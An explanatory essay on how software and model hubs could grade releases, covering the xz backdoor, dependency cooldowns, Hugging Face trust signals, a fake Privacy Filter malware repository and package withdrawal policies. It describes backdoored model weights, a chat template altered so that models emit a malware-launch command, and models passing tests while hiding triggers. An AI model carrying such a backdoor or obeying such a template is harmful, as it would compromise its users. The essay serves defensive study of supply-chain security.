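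Docker Hub, the main site for container images (bundles of a program and what it needs to run), gives its Official Images short names such as "debian". Other publishers' images carry an account name, as in "someone/debian". A team that Docker funds reviews changes to the Official Images' build files in public. Docker also has a Verified Publisher badge, which confirms which company runs an account but does not mean that the company's images have been reviewed. Many users probably mistake both badges for a promise of safety.

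### Review before admission

Some repositories don't host a package until it has passed a review. CRAN, the main package repository for the statistical language R, runs standard automatic checks on each submission, and volunteers look at new packages by hand. CRAN keeps checking packages after admitting them. When a new version of R or of another package causes errors, CRAN gives the maintainer a deadline, and if the maintainer doesn't fix them by then, it moves the package to an archive. The old files remain available there, but R's normal install command no longer finds them. A package's presence on CRAN therefore shows that it currently installs and passes the checks, but is little evidence that its statistics are right.

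Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, reviews the recipe it uses to build each program. Contributors propose additions and updates on GitHub, automatic tests build the program, and a maintainer approves the change. New programs need an open-source licence and some evidence that people already use them. The recipe includes the hash of the program's source archive, so users get the source specified in the approved recipe, but Homebrew's volunteers don't audit the source itself. Users can also add other people's collections, which Homebrew doesn't review.

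This kind of review depends on volunteers' time. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and publishes them without reviewing them first. Hugging Face could likewise review only a small selection in advance.

### Grading the project rather than the release

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that hosts Kubernetes and other software for running services in data centres, grades whole projects. New projects start in the sandbox, which is open to experiments. To move up to incubating, a project must show that independent organisations use it in production. To graduate, it also needs maintainers from more than one organisation, documented rules for making decisions and an independent security audit with published results. A committee of technical experts votes on each promotion.

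Some public bodies grade their own projects similarly. *Maturity Models*, from DSACMS, the digital service of the US agency that runs Medicare, sorts its open-source repositories into five tiers by development practices, collaboration, community engagement and governance.

These grades help a company judge whether a project will still exist in five years and whether somebody will answer a security report. They don't cover individual releases, so a graduated project can still publish a faulty version. On a model hub, a similar grade would describe whether the publisher responds to complaints, publishes its tests and issues corrected versions. It would help most with large laboratories, since many people who upload fine-tunes work alone and never return to them.

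### The xz backdoor of March 2024

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on it in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). A person using the name Jia Tan contributed useful patches from late 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the project's tired volunteer maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and on 24 February 2024 released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor. On several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz, so the attacker could have run commands on those computers without logging in.

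A project-level grade might have revealed the weakness that the attacker exploited, the project's reliance on a single overworked volunteer. It might also have made things worse, because the project looked healthier once Jia Tan became a second, very active maintainer.

Version 5.6.0 of xz-utils, which contained a backdoor, met Debian's conditions for moving from unstable to testing. The developers uploaded their second build of it to unstable on 28 February, and Debian's *News for package xz-utils* records its move to testing on 5 March, six days later. Version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor, reached unstable on 27 March after someone using another probably fake identity had asked Debian to update, but it never reached testing. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March, and Debian's security team restored the 5.4.5 code the same day. They numbered the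 replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5" so that installers would treat it as an upgrade, and it moved to testing after one day, without the normal wait.

Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, confirmed that testing, unstable and the separate experimental collection had contained compromised packages. Debian's record for the vulnerability, *CVE-2024-3094*, lists the stable releases as not affected. Debian nevertheless stopped building packages on 30 March to reinstall its build machines, in case the malware had spread to them.

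Fedora, a distribution that Red Hat sponsors, has a similar sequence. New versions go first to Rawhide, the development branch, and updates for a numbered release pass through a repository for testers. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* reports that the backdoored package reached Rawhide and the testing repository of Fedora 40, then in beta, but not Fedora 40's stable repository, Fedora 38 or Fedora 39. Pre-release versions enable the testing repository by default, so beta users could receive the package without choosing to.

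It is less clear whether the backdoor worked in Fedora 40. Red Hat (2024) found two affected package versions there but believed the malicious code had not taken effect. People who work on Fedora disagreed in the comments on the magazine's article and considered at least one build vulnerable. A later build seems to have been safe by accident, because it left out a feature the backdoor needed.

Luck played a larger part in the backdoor's discovery than in Debian stable's escape from it. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reported that Freund was investigating slow remote logins on a computer running Debian unstable. Few people would have traced a delay of about half a second to a compression library, but he encountered it on Debian's lowest tier, where faults are supposed to surface. Others had noticed symptoms too. By 4 March, the library was causing memory-checker errors on Red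 Hat's distributions, and Jia Tan responded with a misleading explanation and an updated backdoor that avoided them.

Debian stable doesn't take in ordinary new versions between releases, and its next freeze was almost a year away, so the backdoor would have had to stay hidden at least until then to get into a stable release. Fedora had much less time. Fedora 40 was to be the starting point for the next Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies run, and according to Fedora Magazine, a discovery two or three months later would have been too late to keep the backdoor out of that release. The waiting period for Debian testing didn't protect its users, because the backdoor went unnoticed for far longer.

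The other designs did no better than Debian testing. Arch's maintainers packaged the compromised release for the official repositories, and CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, listed Arch among the affected distributions. Arch users escaped the known attack because Arch's login program doesn't load the library. Homebrew's review also let version 5.6.1 through. Debian's newer reproducibility rule wouldn't have helped either, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive that Debian builds from. A rebuild from that archive would have produced the same backdoored file.

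Old copies also kept their good label. More than 15 months after the discovery, the security firm Binarly found 12 official Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor, the Linux news site It's FOSS reported. Docker's label applies to the name "debian", so it covers every old image under that name.

### Dependency cooldowns

Developers can also create a tier without the repository's help by setting their installer to refuse releases younger than, say, three days. This practice, called a dependency cooldown, uses age as a grade, on the theory that somebody will find a malicious release and the repository will remove it before the waiting period ends.

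*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) traces much of the recent interest in cooldowns to the security engineer William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Defenders usually detected an attack less than a week after exploitation began, and Woodruff estimated that a seven-day cooldown would cut exposure by 80 to 90 per cent. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* makes a similar argument from 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026. In September 2025, for example, attackers published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. The repository removed the malicious versions about two hours later.

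In 2026, after attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models, PyPI's security staff recommended cooldowns, which delay the updates a developer asks for. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives three days as an example and advises developers to set the cooldown for their whole computer, so that it applies to every installation. It also recommends a lock file, which prevents unexpected updates by recording the exact version and hash of everything a program depends on.

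Other tools followed, including Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing the update (GitHub, 2026, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). By September, npm, Yarn, Bundler and others had a cooldown setting (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). Rust's developers planned an optional one for version 1.100 (Gooding, 2026, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*). Each user's software enforces the cooldown, so the cooldown fails when that software is out of date. Nesbitt mentions an attack in which an old version of the installer pnpm ignored the setting.

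Waiting is dangerous when the new release closes a security hole. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack everyone who still has the old version. Debian's testing distribution has the same problem. Debian's security team doesn't manage its updates, and the Debian Wiki warns that the two-day minimum and unfinished changes to related packages can delay security fixes.

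Most tools therefore exempt security updates. Dependabot proposes them immediately. Renovate, a similar tool, and Hex, the Elixir package manager, can also lift the delay when there is a published security advisory. PyPI advises developers to combine a cooldown with a scanner that detects known vulnerabilities in their dependencies. A security fix that nobody has announced as one still has to wait.

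Some readers of Brockmeier's article worried that an attacker could abuse the exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. Another reader replied that a vulnerability report attracts attention, which an attacker wants to avoid. That is plausible for a stolen account whose real owner is watching, but less reassuring for a case like xz, where the attacker was a trusted maintainer and could have written a convincing report.

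Cooldowns also depend on someone examining the release during the delay. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson objected that cautious users turn everyone who hasn't configured a delay into unpaid testers, and learn about an attack only because those people suffer it. Woodruff replied that the work falls mainly to security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly and scan new packages whether or not ordinary users install them. He also doubted that everyone would ever adopt a cooldown.

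Past attacks don't show how well cooldowns would work if most users adopted them. Nearly everyone installed new releases immediately when those attacks happened, so some of the quick discoveries may have come from victims. If most users waited, the attacks that scanners miss might take longer to surface. Patient attackers can also outlast any cooldown that people would accept. When Freund reported the xz backdoor, version 5.6.0 had been public for 33 days, and GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against backdoors that lie dormant.

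Paterson would rather have the repository itself hold each release for a few days before distributing it, while scanners and volunteers examine it. This would protect people who never change their settings. It would also make stolen passwords less useful, because the real maintainers would hear about an unauthorised release before anyone could install it. But developers who publish several packages that depend on each other would have to wait for each one in turn, and urgent fixes would still need an exemption. Woodruff agreed that such a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from people used to it.

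Model hubs could try either approach, and the benefit would depend on the type of threat. A three-day delay would give Hugging Face's malware scanners, and the people who report suspicious repositories, time to act. Hardly anyone tests the weights of an ordinary new fine-tune for hidden behaviour, in its first three days or later, so its age would be almost no evidence of whether it has a backdoor.

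## Grading models: the evidence a tier could rest on

No large public model hub appears to have a system like Debian's, which promotes packages that meet published conditions. Hugging Face's documentation has pages on malware scanning, gating, evaluation results and moderation, but none on a grade that a model can earn or lose. Visitors see several signals on a model's page and must judge for themselves how much each one proves.

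### What the signals on a model page prove

A verified badge on an organisation's page shows that the organisation controls an internet domain, such as that of its company website. Hugging Face adds the badge when an organisation has verified its domain and requires an administrator to approve new members whose email addresses match it. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists this approval setting among the features of paid plans. GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* describes a similar badge that also depends on proof of domain ownership.

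This check is useful because an account's name doesn't prove who owns it. In 2024 the security tester 5stars217 reported in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that any user could create a Hugging Face organisation under any unused name. Employees who found a stranger's organisation under their company's name asked to join it and sometimes uploaded models there. Hugging Face (2026) reported that more than 30 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had verified accounts by March 2026. The badge identifies the account's owner but doesn't show that anyone has examined the owner's models.

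Hugging Face adds one download to a model's count whenever its servers receive a request for a particular file in the repository, by default "config.json". Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that this includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without transferring the file. In GGUF repositories every GGUF file counts, so copying a repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads.

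Download counts also include repeat requests by the same user. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts can look like hundreds of users, and AI World notes that some people download a model repeatedly to raise its count. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers counts of unique downloaders only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. The standard count covers the last 30 days, according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*, and a separate counter covers all time.

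Likes are clicks from registered accounts. Likes and visits together determine a model's position in the trending list, according to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*. A high position brings more visits, which help keep the model there, so trending rank measures attention that comes partly from the ranking itself.

Scan badges come from inspecting the files. Hugging Face scans every file at each change and marks it "ok" or infected. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with neither badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. An "ok" badge means only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous. A warning can also be wrong, because code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. Scanning has the great advantage that it can cover everything. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company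 had scanned 4 million models within months of starting work with Hugging Face in October 2024.

The scanning page also advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository will "appear back as safe". That label describes the current files, and someone who downloaded the repository before the removal still has the flagged file.

Evaluation results look most like evidence for a grade. In February 2026 Hugging Face launched Community Evals, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). It lets the repository of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) host a leaderboard and collect scores from model repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a "verified" badge on a score means the test ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source evaluation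 program. A "community" badge marks a score that someone has proposed but the model's owner has not accepted. Other scores may be backed only by the publisher's word or a link to a source.

The word "verified" has a different meaning on Evaluation Cards, a site run by EvalEval, a coalition that works on AI evaluation. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark there shows that the organisation submitted the numbers through its own Hugging Face account. Elsewhere, "verified" beside a company's name shows who controls a domain, and beside a test score it shows where the test ran. Of the three marks, only the one beside a test score rules out that the publisher made up the number.

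Model cards could explain a model's weaknesses, but few do. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Publishers had documented an evaluation for only 15.9 per cent of them and risks for 2.2 per cent. Among 7,902 open-source models with fuller records, publishers who reported evaluations were much more likely to describe risks. But among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's main language-model leaderboard, publishers of higher-scoring models were less likely to do so. The study can't show why, but a good score is poor evidence that the publisher looked for faults.

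A card is also easy to copy. In May 2026, somebody used a copied card and inflated popularity figures to get malware to the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A fake repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", copied the model card from the genuine one, "openai/privacy-filter", almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. HiddenLayer found that the instructions differed in one place, where the fake card told users to copy the whole repository to their computer and run a script, "start.bat" on Windows or "loader.py" on Linux and macOS.

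The Python script first printed fake training output from a dummy model to look like an ordinary loader. A function named as if it checked the files' integrity then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command set off a series of downloads, ending with a program that collected browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attackers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

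HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May. By then the repository was first on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these figures were almost certainly inflated. The clearest evidence is the names of the 667 accounts that liked the repository. 504 were a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 were an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the script.

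Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, 13 days earlier. These repositories contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address, and their names borrowed from well-known model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek. After HiddenLayer reported its findings, Hugging Face confirmed that the fake Privacy Filter broke its terms and disabled access to it (The Hacker News, 2026).

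Every signal a hurried visitor would have checked was misleading. The card was detailed because OpenAI had written it, and the trending position gave the repository an audience that an unknown account would not normally have. The account's name could have helped, and so could the instruction to run a script, because a model that loads in a standard library does not need a batch file.

The case also shows that popularity is a poor basis for a grade even when nobody is cheating, because attackers could produce downloads, visits and likes without improving the artifact. A useful grade needs evidence that is harder to fake than to earn honestly, such as control of a well-known domain or a test that somebody else runs.

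### Curated lists and openness classes

Ollama's model library comes closer to a tier. When a user types a bare name such as "qwen3", Ollama fetches the model from the default collection, "library". According to jonathanding, models from other publishers carry an account name, as in "myuser/custom-model". The design resembles Docker Hub's short names for official images. It gives users some protection, because typing a famous model's bare name will not fetch a stranger's upload.

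However, the library shows which models were chosen without giving the evidence for choosing them. Ollama (2026) describes it as the list of models the program supports, which is a statement about compatibility. A model name without a tag fetches whichever version is currently tagged "latest", so the same command can fetch different files in March and June. A model is either in the library or not, with no intermediate step for a good model from an unknown author.

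The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, grades models in its Model Openness Framework by how much of each model the developers have published. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a model card and evaluation results. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, the highest, also requires the training data and the code that prepared it. All of this must be released under open licences.

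A model's openness class does not measure its safety. A model trained to produce abuse could reach Class I if its maker released the data and code, and would then rank above a carefully tested model with private training data. The classes still help a grader, because reviewers can search published data for poisoned documents and use published code to repeat the developer's tests. A hub could show the openness class beside a separate safety grade.

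### An illustrative ladder

The four-step ladder below illustrates how a hub could turn these kinds of evidence into grades. No hub uses it, and its time limits are arbitrary.

| Step | Evidence required | Who checks | Cost | What causes demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Automatic scans have finished and found no known malware | The hub's scanners | Minutes of computing per upload | A flagged file leads to a temporary block on downloads |
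| Publisher identified | The publisher has proved control of a domain or a long-standing account elsewhere, and logs in with a second factor | The hub, once per account and again at intervals | Low | The domain lapses, a thief takes over the account, or the identity turns out to be false |
| Tested | One revision runs no code of its own on loading, a reviewer has read its chat template, and someone other than the publisher has run a published list of tests | The hub or an independent tester | Hours of computing and some staff time per revision | Somebody reproduces a serious fault, or a test proves unreliable |
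| Maintained | The revision is tested, and for six months its publisher has answered every serious report within 14 days | The hub, from its record of complaints | Little for the hub, continuing work for the publisher | A serious report goes unanswered |

New uploads normally have the status "unreviewed". This status does not imply wrongdoing, and the model stays available. A new model from a famous laboratory also starts without a test grade, though its publisher may already have an identity badge.

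"Publisher identified" would have helped with the fake Privacy Filter only if the badge displayed the domain. The attackers could have proved control of a domain they had bought, but not of openai.com. A plain tick would have made "Open-OSS" look official, whereas an unfamiliar domain might have made people hesitate. The second login factor is needed because an attacker who takes over an honest account inherits its badge. 5stars217 expected attackers to target popular publishers' accounts, as they had on npm, and recommended a compulsory second factor for widely used models.

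The "tested" tier takes the most work because somebody has to run the model. A reasonable list of tests would include checking the scores that the publisher advertises, trying a set of harmful requests, and comparing the model with its parent if it has one. The grade should name the tests so that users can see what was left out, and others must be able to repeat the results. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute and EvalEval on that problem for benchmarks. Detectors miss many backdoors, so a pass can only mean that the listed tests found nothing.

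"Maintained" measures the publisher's conduct, like the project grades for cloud software, but it applies only to a publisher with at least one tested revision. A company can use it to judge whether somebody is likely to answer when the model fails. Many popular models would lose this grade quickly. Bourdois (2025) found in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* that only 6 of the 16 individuals among the 50 most downloaded publishers had released a new model that year. The most downloaded individual, Jonatas Grosman, had published nothing new for three years. A publisher can answer reports without releasing new models, so these figures only suggest how many are inactive.

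Demotion from "Maintained" should leave the "Tested" grade in place, because the files haven't changed and the results still describe them.

### Attaching the grade to a hash

Trusting a model by its name is risky because its files can change while the name stays the same. An account called Mir2k uploaded two GGUF models with a Windows remote-control program hidden in the unread space after the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reported that on 26 November 2026 the account kept the repositories' names but changed the chat templates so that the models would begin their replies with a command that started the program. Copies from before that day contain the program but not the instruction that launches it.

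If a hub had graded the model by name on 25 November, the grade would also have covered the more dangerous file that was there the next day. A grade tied to the revision's hash would have stopped applying when the template changed. But the earlier file already contained the hidden program, so a careless grader could still have missed it. Comparing the GGUF file's length with the end of its last block of weights would have revealed the program.

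Hugging Face's format for evaluation results has an optional field for the hash of the benchmark's revision, but the documentation lists no matching field for the model's revision. A score can therefore stay on the page after the owner replaces the weights that were tested. A proper record of a grade would contain the hash of the model's revision, the name and version of each test, the date, and the name of whoever ran the tests.

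Programs could then use the grade directly:

1. A developer asks for a model by name and sets the minimum grade to "Tested".
2. The library asks the hub for the newest revision with that grade.
3. It downloads that revision and records its hash, so that the next installation fetches the same files.
4. When the publisher uploads a new revision, the program keeps using the old one until the new one passes.

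The arrangement gives users the benefit of Debian's testing distribution without making every publisher wait, since anyone who wants the newest files can leave the minimum unset. Like Debian testing, it handles urgent repairs poorly. If the old revision turns out to have a serious fault, the hub has to demote it at once, and programs that require "Tested" will have nothing to download until the repaired revision passes.

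A hash also covers only the files in the repository. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from another site, and HiddenLayer pointed out that this let the attackers replace the malware without changing the repository. The hash could therefore have stayed the same. The "Tested" step has to exclude any revision that runs its own code on loading, because testing the files can't cover what that code might download later.

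### A graded model, a fine-tune and a quantized copy

Suppose a laboratory publishes a language model called Heron, and one revision of it is graded "Tested". Someone outside the laboratory trains that revision further on nursing exam questions and uploads the result as Heron-Nurse. A volunteer known for reliable conversions then makes a quantized copy, Heron-Nurse-GGUF, which nurses run on their laptops. The copy still has the famous Heron name, but the model has been modified twice since it was graded.

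None of Heron's test results describe Heron-Nurse, because a stranger has trained it further. Heron-Nurse might now be better at nursing questions, refuse fewer harmful requests and contain a backdoor, all at the same time. Its card probably names Heron as the parent, but the uploader fills in that field. Heron-Nurse therefore starts as "Unreviewed".

The volunteer who published the GGUF copy is well known, and the hub may already have identified them. Their identity is good evidence that the conversion was honest, but they never examined what the stranger did. If the hub displayed only "Publisher identified", users might apply the volunteer's reputation to the stranger's weights. The hub should also show that the parent, Heron-Nurse, is unreviewed. Even if Heron-Nurse had passed its tests, the copy would need its own tests, because quantization can bring out behaviour that doesn't appear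 at full precision.

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in Heron and publishes the trigger. The hub demotes Heron, and it can reasonably put a warning on both descendants before anyone has tested them, because further training may weaken a backdoor but often leaves it working. The warning means only that there is a specific reason to check, so it still applies after the model has changed, unlike a grade, which means that particular files behaved well in particular tests.

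The kind of fault determines which descendants should get a warning. A malicious Python script in Heron's repository affects Heron-Nurse only if its maker copied the script. A harmful chat template reaches the GGUF file only if each maker along the way kept it. A fault in the weights is the most likely to reach both descendants, and a restrictive licence can bind their makers whatever they did to the model. If the hub sent every warning to the publishers of every descendant, they would soon ignore them.

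Once investigators know the trigger, checking the descendants takes far less work than the original search. By August 2026 Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and roughly 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quoted. If loading a model and trying one trigger took ten minutes, checking them all would take about 25,000 machine hours, or ten and a half days on 100 machines. A hub could begin with the most used descendants and clear each warning as the result came in.

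This process depends on knowing which models each one was derived from. A fine-tune whose maker left out the parent's name would get no warning, and a maker who falsely named a famous parent would get unearned attention. A hub could check declared parents by comparing the weights, because light fine-tuning leaves them close to the original. A model can also descend from a company's release through an intermediary. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. A record of only the first or last parent would omit part of the chain.

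### Warranties, gaming and small publishers

Critics of grading can fairly object that people will read "Tested" as "safe", regardless of the small print. On its scanning page, Hugging Face describes a repository as "safe" again once its owner has removed the flagged file. A grade could do harm if users skipped precautions they would take with an unlabelled model, such as running it without access to their files.

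Naming each tier after its check and showing the date, as in "passed these four tests on 3 December", would help keep people from reading too much into a grade. Many visitors will still see only the label. But people already choose models by signals that imply safety without evidence, and the fake Privacy Filter benefited from that. A narrow grade that people read too much into seems better than a trending rank that anyone can inflate. A program can apply a minimum grade automatically, but the developer who sets the minimum can still misread what the grade means.

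Publishers can also game tests. Once a list of questions is public, a developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Chakraborti and colleagues describe developers who climbed leaderboards through repeated submissions and small adjustments that made no substantive improvement. Hugging Face's "verified" scores prevent developers from inventing numbers, but a model trained on the questions will still do well when tested on the company's machines.

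A grader can reduce the incentive to inflate scores by publishing only whether a model passed, since scoring further above the threshold then brings no benefit. It can also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so the grader should report the public and secret results separately. An attacker could still get a model with a hidden trigger through both sets of questions. The tests are more useful against careless publishers and exaggerated claims, which are probably far more common.

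According to a newer version of Hugging Face's documentation, a model's owner can remove a community score they dispute by closing the proposal that submitted it. That may be sensible for a badly measured benchmark score, but if a grading system handled complaints the same way, owners could delete the evidence against them. A third party would therefore have to decide disputes and keep a record of them.

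Grading could also disadvantage small publishers. A company has a domain, staff to answer complaints and money for tests, while a student with a good fine-tune may have none of these. If employers forbid models graded below "Tested", the student's model loses users however good it is. Among Bourdois's 50 leading publishers, companies already accounted for 63.2 per cent of downloads and individuals for 12.1 per cent.

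The hub can lower this barrier by making identification free and accepting a long-lived pseudonymous account in place of a company domain. It can also pay for the tests itself and choose which models to test by how much they are used. Grosman had barely 300 followers when the study appeared, but his models had more downloads than any other individual's, so choosing by use would reach some developers who have no marketing support. The "Maintained" step would still favour organisations, because answering reports for years takes work. That advantage seems justified as long as the label describes the support a model gets and is not a condition for the test grade.

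### Reviewing a hub with millions of models

Nobody can test millions of models in depth. A first pass of two hours on each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million model repositories would take about 6.5 million hours, a year's work for more than 3,000 people. Supporters of grading reply that most of those models hardly matter, and often cite the figure that fifty publishers account for over 80 per cent of downloads.

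In Bourdois's study, which used data from 1 October 2025, the 50 leading publishers had 36.5 billion of the hub's 45.4 billion downloads, or 80.22 per cent. Bourdois sometimes counts several accounts as one publisher. Google's total, for example, combines four accounts, and LM Studio's includes a volunteer's personal account, which Bourdois hesitated to count with the company's. Together the 50 had published 72,423 models, so reviewing all those models would still be an enormous task.

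In the same study, the 1,000 most downloaded models accounted for 77.89 per cent of all downloads. This result is more useful to a hub because one reviewer, spending two hours on each model, could cover them all in about a year.

Later counts also show that downloads are highly concentrated. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that the top 200 models had 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. By August, 1.5 per cent of repositories had 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). At the hub's November size, 1.5 per cent would be about 49,000 repositories, which would take about 49 person-years to review at the same pace.

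Downloads are a poor measure of which models are dangerous, however. Among the 50 leading publishers' models whose size Bourdois could establish, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 92.48 per cent of downloads. Many are old tools for classifying or searching text. BERT, a family of language models that Google released in 2018, accounted for 64 per cent of Google's downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the most downloaded model in a July 2026 snapshot, with 255.4 million downloads. This small model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning.

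Automated systems can fetch such models repeatedly, while someone who runs a chatbot at home needs to download it only once. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) compiled weekly downloads for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The total was 2.2 billion, about a twentieth of Bourdois's. The two studies cover different sets of models and count differently, so a hub should be wary of any exact share. AI World reported that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 rose in the ranking when Longpre and colleagues counted each user once. Over one year, the models of the LM Studio community, which people run on their own computers, came first.

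A review queue should therefore combine total downloads, unique users and sudden growth. An unknown account that gains 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is either a success or a fraud, so a person should check it. The hub could also keep a model off its trending list until somebody has checked it. The list is the hub's own recommendation, and it is short, so this would take far fewer reviewers than checking uploads in advance.

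Even a good queue would miss small attacks. The more popular Mir2k model had 1,488 downloads by 27 November, more than at least half the models on the hub had, but far too few to reach the top 1,000. Protection against models like it has to come from checks light enough to run on every file, such as the search for unread data after the weights, and from someone acting quickly on the first credible report.

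## Withdrawing a software package: deprecation, yanking, quarantine and deletion

Software registries, the public repositories that installers download from, can respond to a report of a bad package without deleting it. Milder steps matter because a registry often has to act before it knows whether the report is right, and because other people's programs may need the package.

An installer requests the package's index page, a machine-readable list of available files, then picks a file from the list and downloads it. A registry can therefore withdraw a release by removing it from the list, or leave it listed with a mark that changes how installers treat it.

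### Deletion by the owner

On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed 273 packages from npm in protest after the company that ran it decided to give the name of one of them, "kik", to the messaging company Kik. Another of the 273 was left-pad, about a dozen lines of code that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. Thousands of projects used it, many of them unknowingly, through other packages that needed it. npm recorded hundreds of failed installations a minute.

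Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical left-pad as version 1.0.0. Many installations kept failing because widely used tools such as Babel relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup, which it had never done before, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

The following week npm stopped owners from removing any version more than 24 hours old without help from its support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other people's installations. npm (2020) later announced that owners could again remove older packages themselves under certain conditions. Under npm's current policy, an owner can remove a new package in its first 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner.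 Nobody can ever reuse the number of a removed version, so "1.1.0" can't come back with different contents.

Checking for dependents has two weaknesses. npm can count the public packages that need left-pad, but not the private software that needs it. Anyone can also create a dependent. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) describes an npm package called "everything" that depended on every public package on the site, which stopped owners from deleting their packages.

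Other registries have different rules on deletion. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, promises not to remove or change anything it has published. Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components* advises developers to fix a faulty component by publishing a corrected release. The Rust registry, crates.io, did not let owners delete anything until early 2025. They can now delete a package less than 72 hours old, or an older one with a single owner, no dependents and fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication (Bieniek 2025, *crates.io*).

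Woodruff and Challande compared 13 registries and found that nine restricted deletion by owners, while PyPI let owners delete anything at any time. In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of a "critical" label that PyPI had given it, not realising that this would also delete every old release. The deletion broke pytest, a popular testing tool, until PyPI's administrators restored the files. In June 2024, the makers of PySimpleGUI changed its licence and deleted nearly all the earlier releases, which users had been downloading about 25,000 times a day.

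Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit on deletions for PyPI. They argued that deletions also hamper investigators, who lose the malware sample and can't easily tell an honest maintainer from an attacker destroying evidence. They rejected npm's dependency rule because PyPI often can't know what a package depends on without running its code. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after the discussion convinced them that a Python standards document was the wrong place to set PyPI's policy, though no one had really answered the case for a limit.

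Denbraver (2025), in a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends that registry administrators be able to delete malicious or illegal packages even when this breaks other software.

### Deprecation and archiving

An author who stops supporting a package usually doesn't need to remove it. On npm, the author can deprecate it instead. The registry still offers the files, but the installer prints a warning written by the author at every download. If the author deprecates the whole package, npm also drops it from search results.

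Python has a similar status, one of four in a standard by Woodruff and Tuesca (2025), in *PEP 792*. (A PEP is a numbered proposal through which Python's developers agree on changes.) PyPA's *Project Status Markers*, the current text from the group that maintains Python's packaging standards, defines each status by what the index must do and what installers may do:

| Status | Index | Installer |
|---|---|---|
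| Active | Accepts uploads and offers downloads | Nothing special |
| Archived | Refuses uploads and offers downloads | May warn that no updates will come |
| Deprecated | Accepts uploads and offers downloads | May warn that the project is obsolete |
| Quarantined | Refuses uploads and offers no downloads | May warn, although there is nothing to install |

These statuses apply to a whole project. Before the standard, PyPI showed them only on its web pages, where programs couldn't easily read them. In August 2025 PyPI began to include them in the index that installers use, starting with active, archived and quarantined. The standard also allows a reason to be given for a status, but PyPI did not publish reasons at the time.

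Warnings have little effect when nobody is watching the installation. Codecov, whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover, deprecated its Python package long before deleting it in April 2023. The deletion still surprised many users, because automated systems had been installing the package and few people read their logs. Model hubs would face the same problem, since programs do much of the downloading there too.

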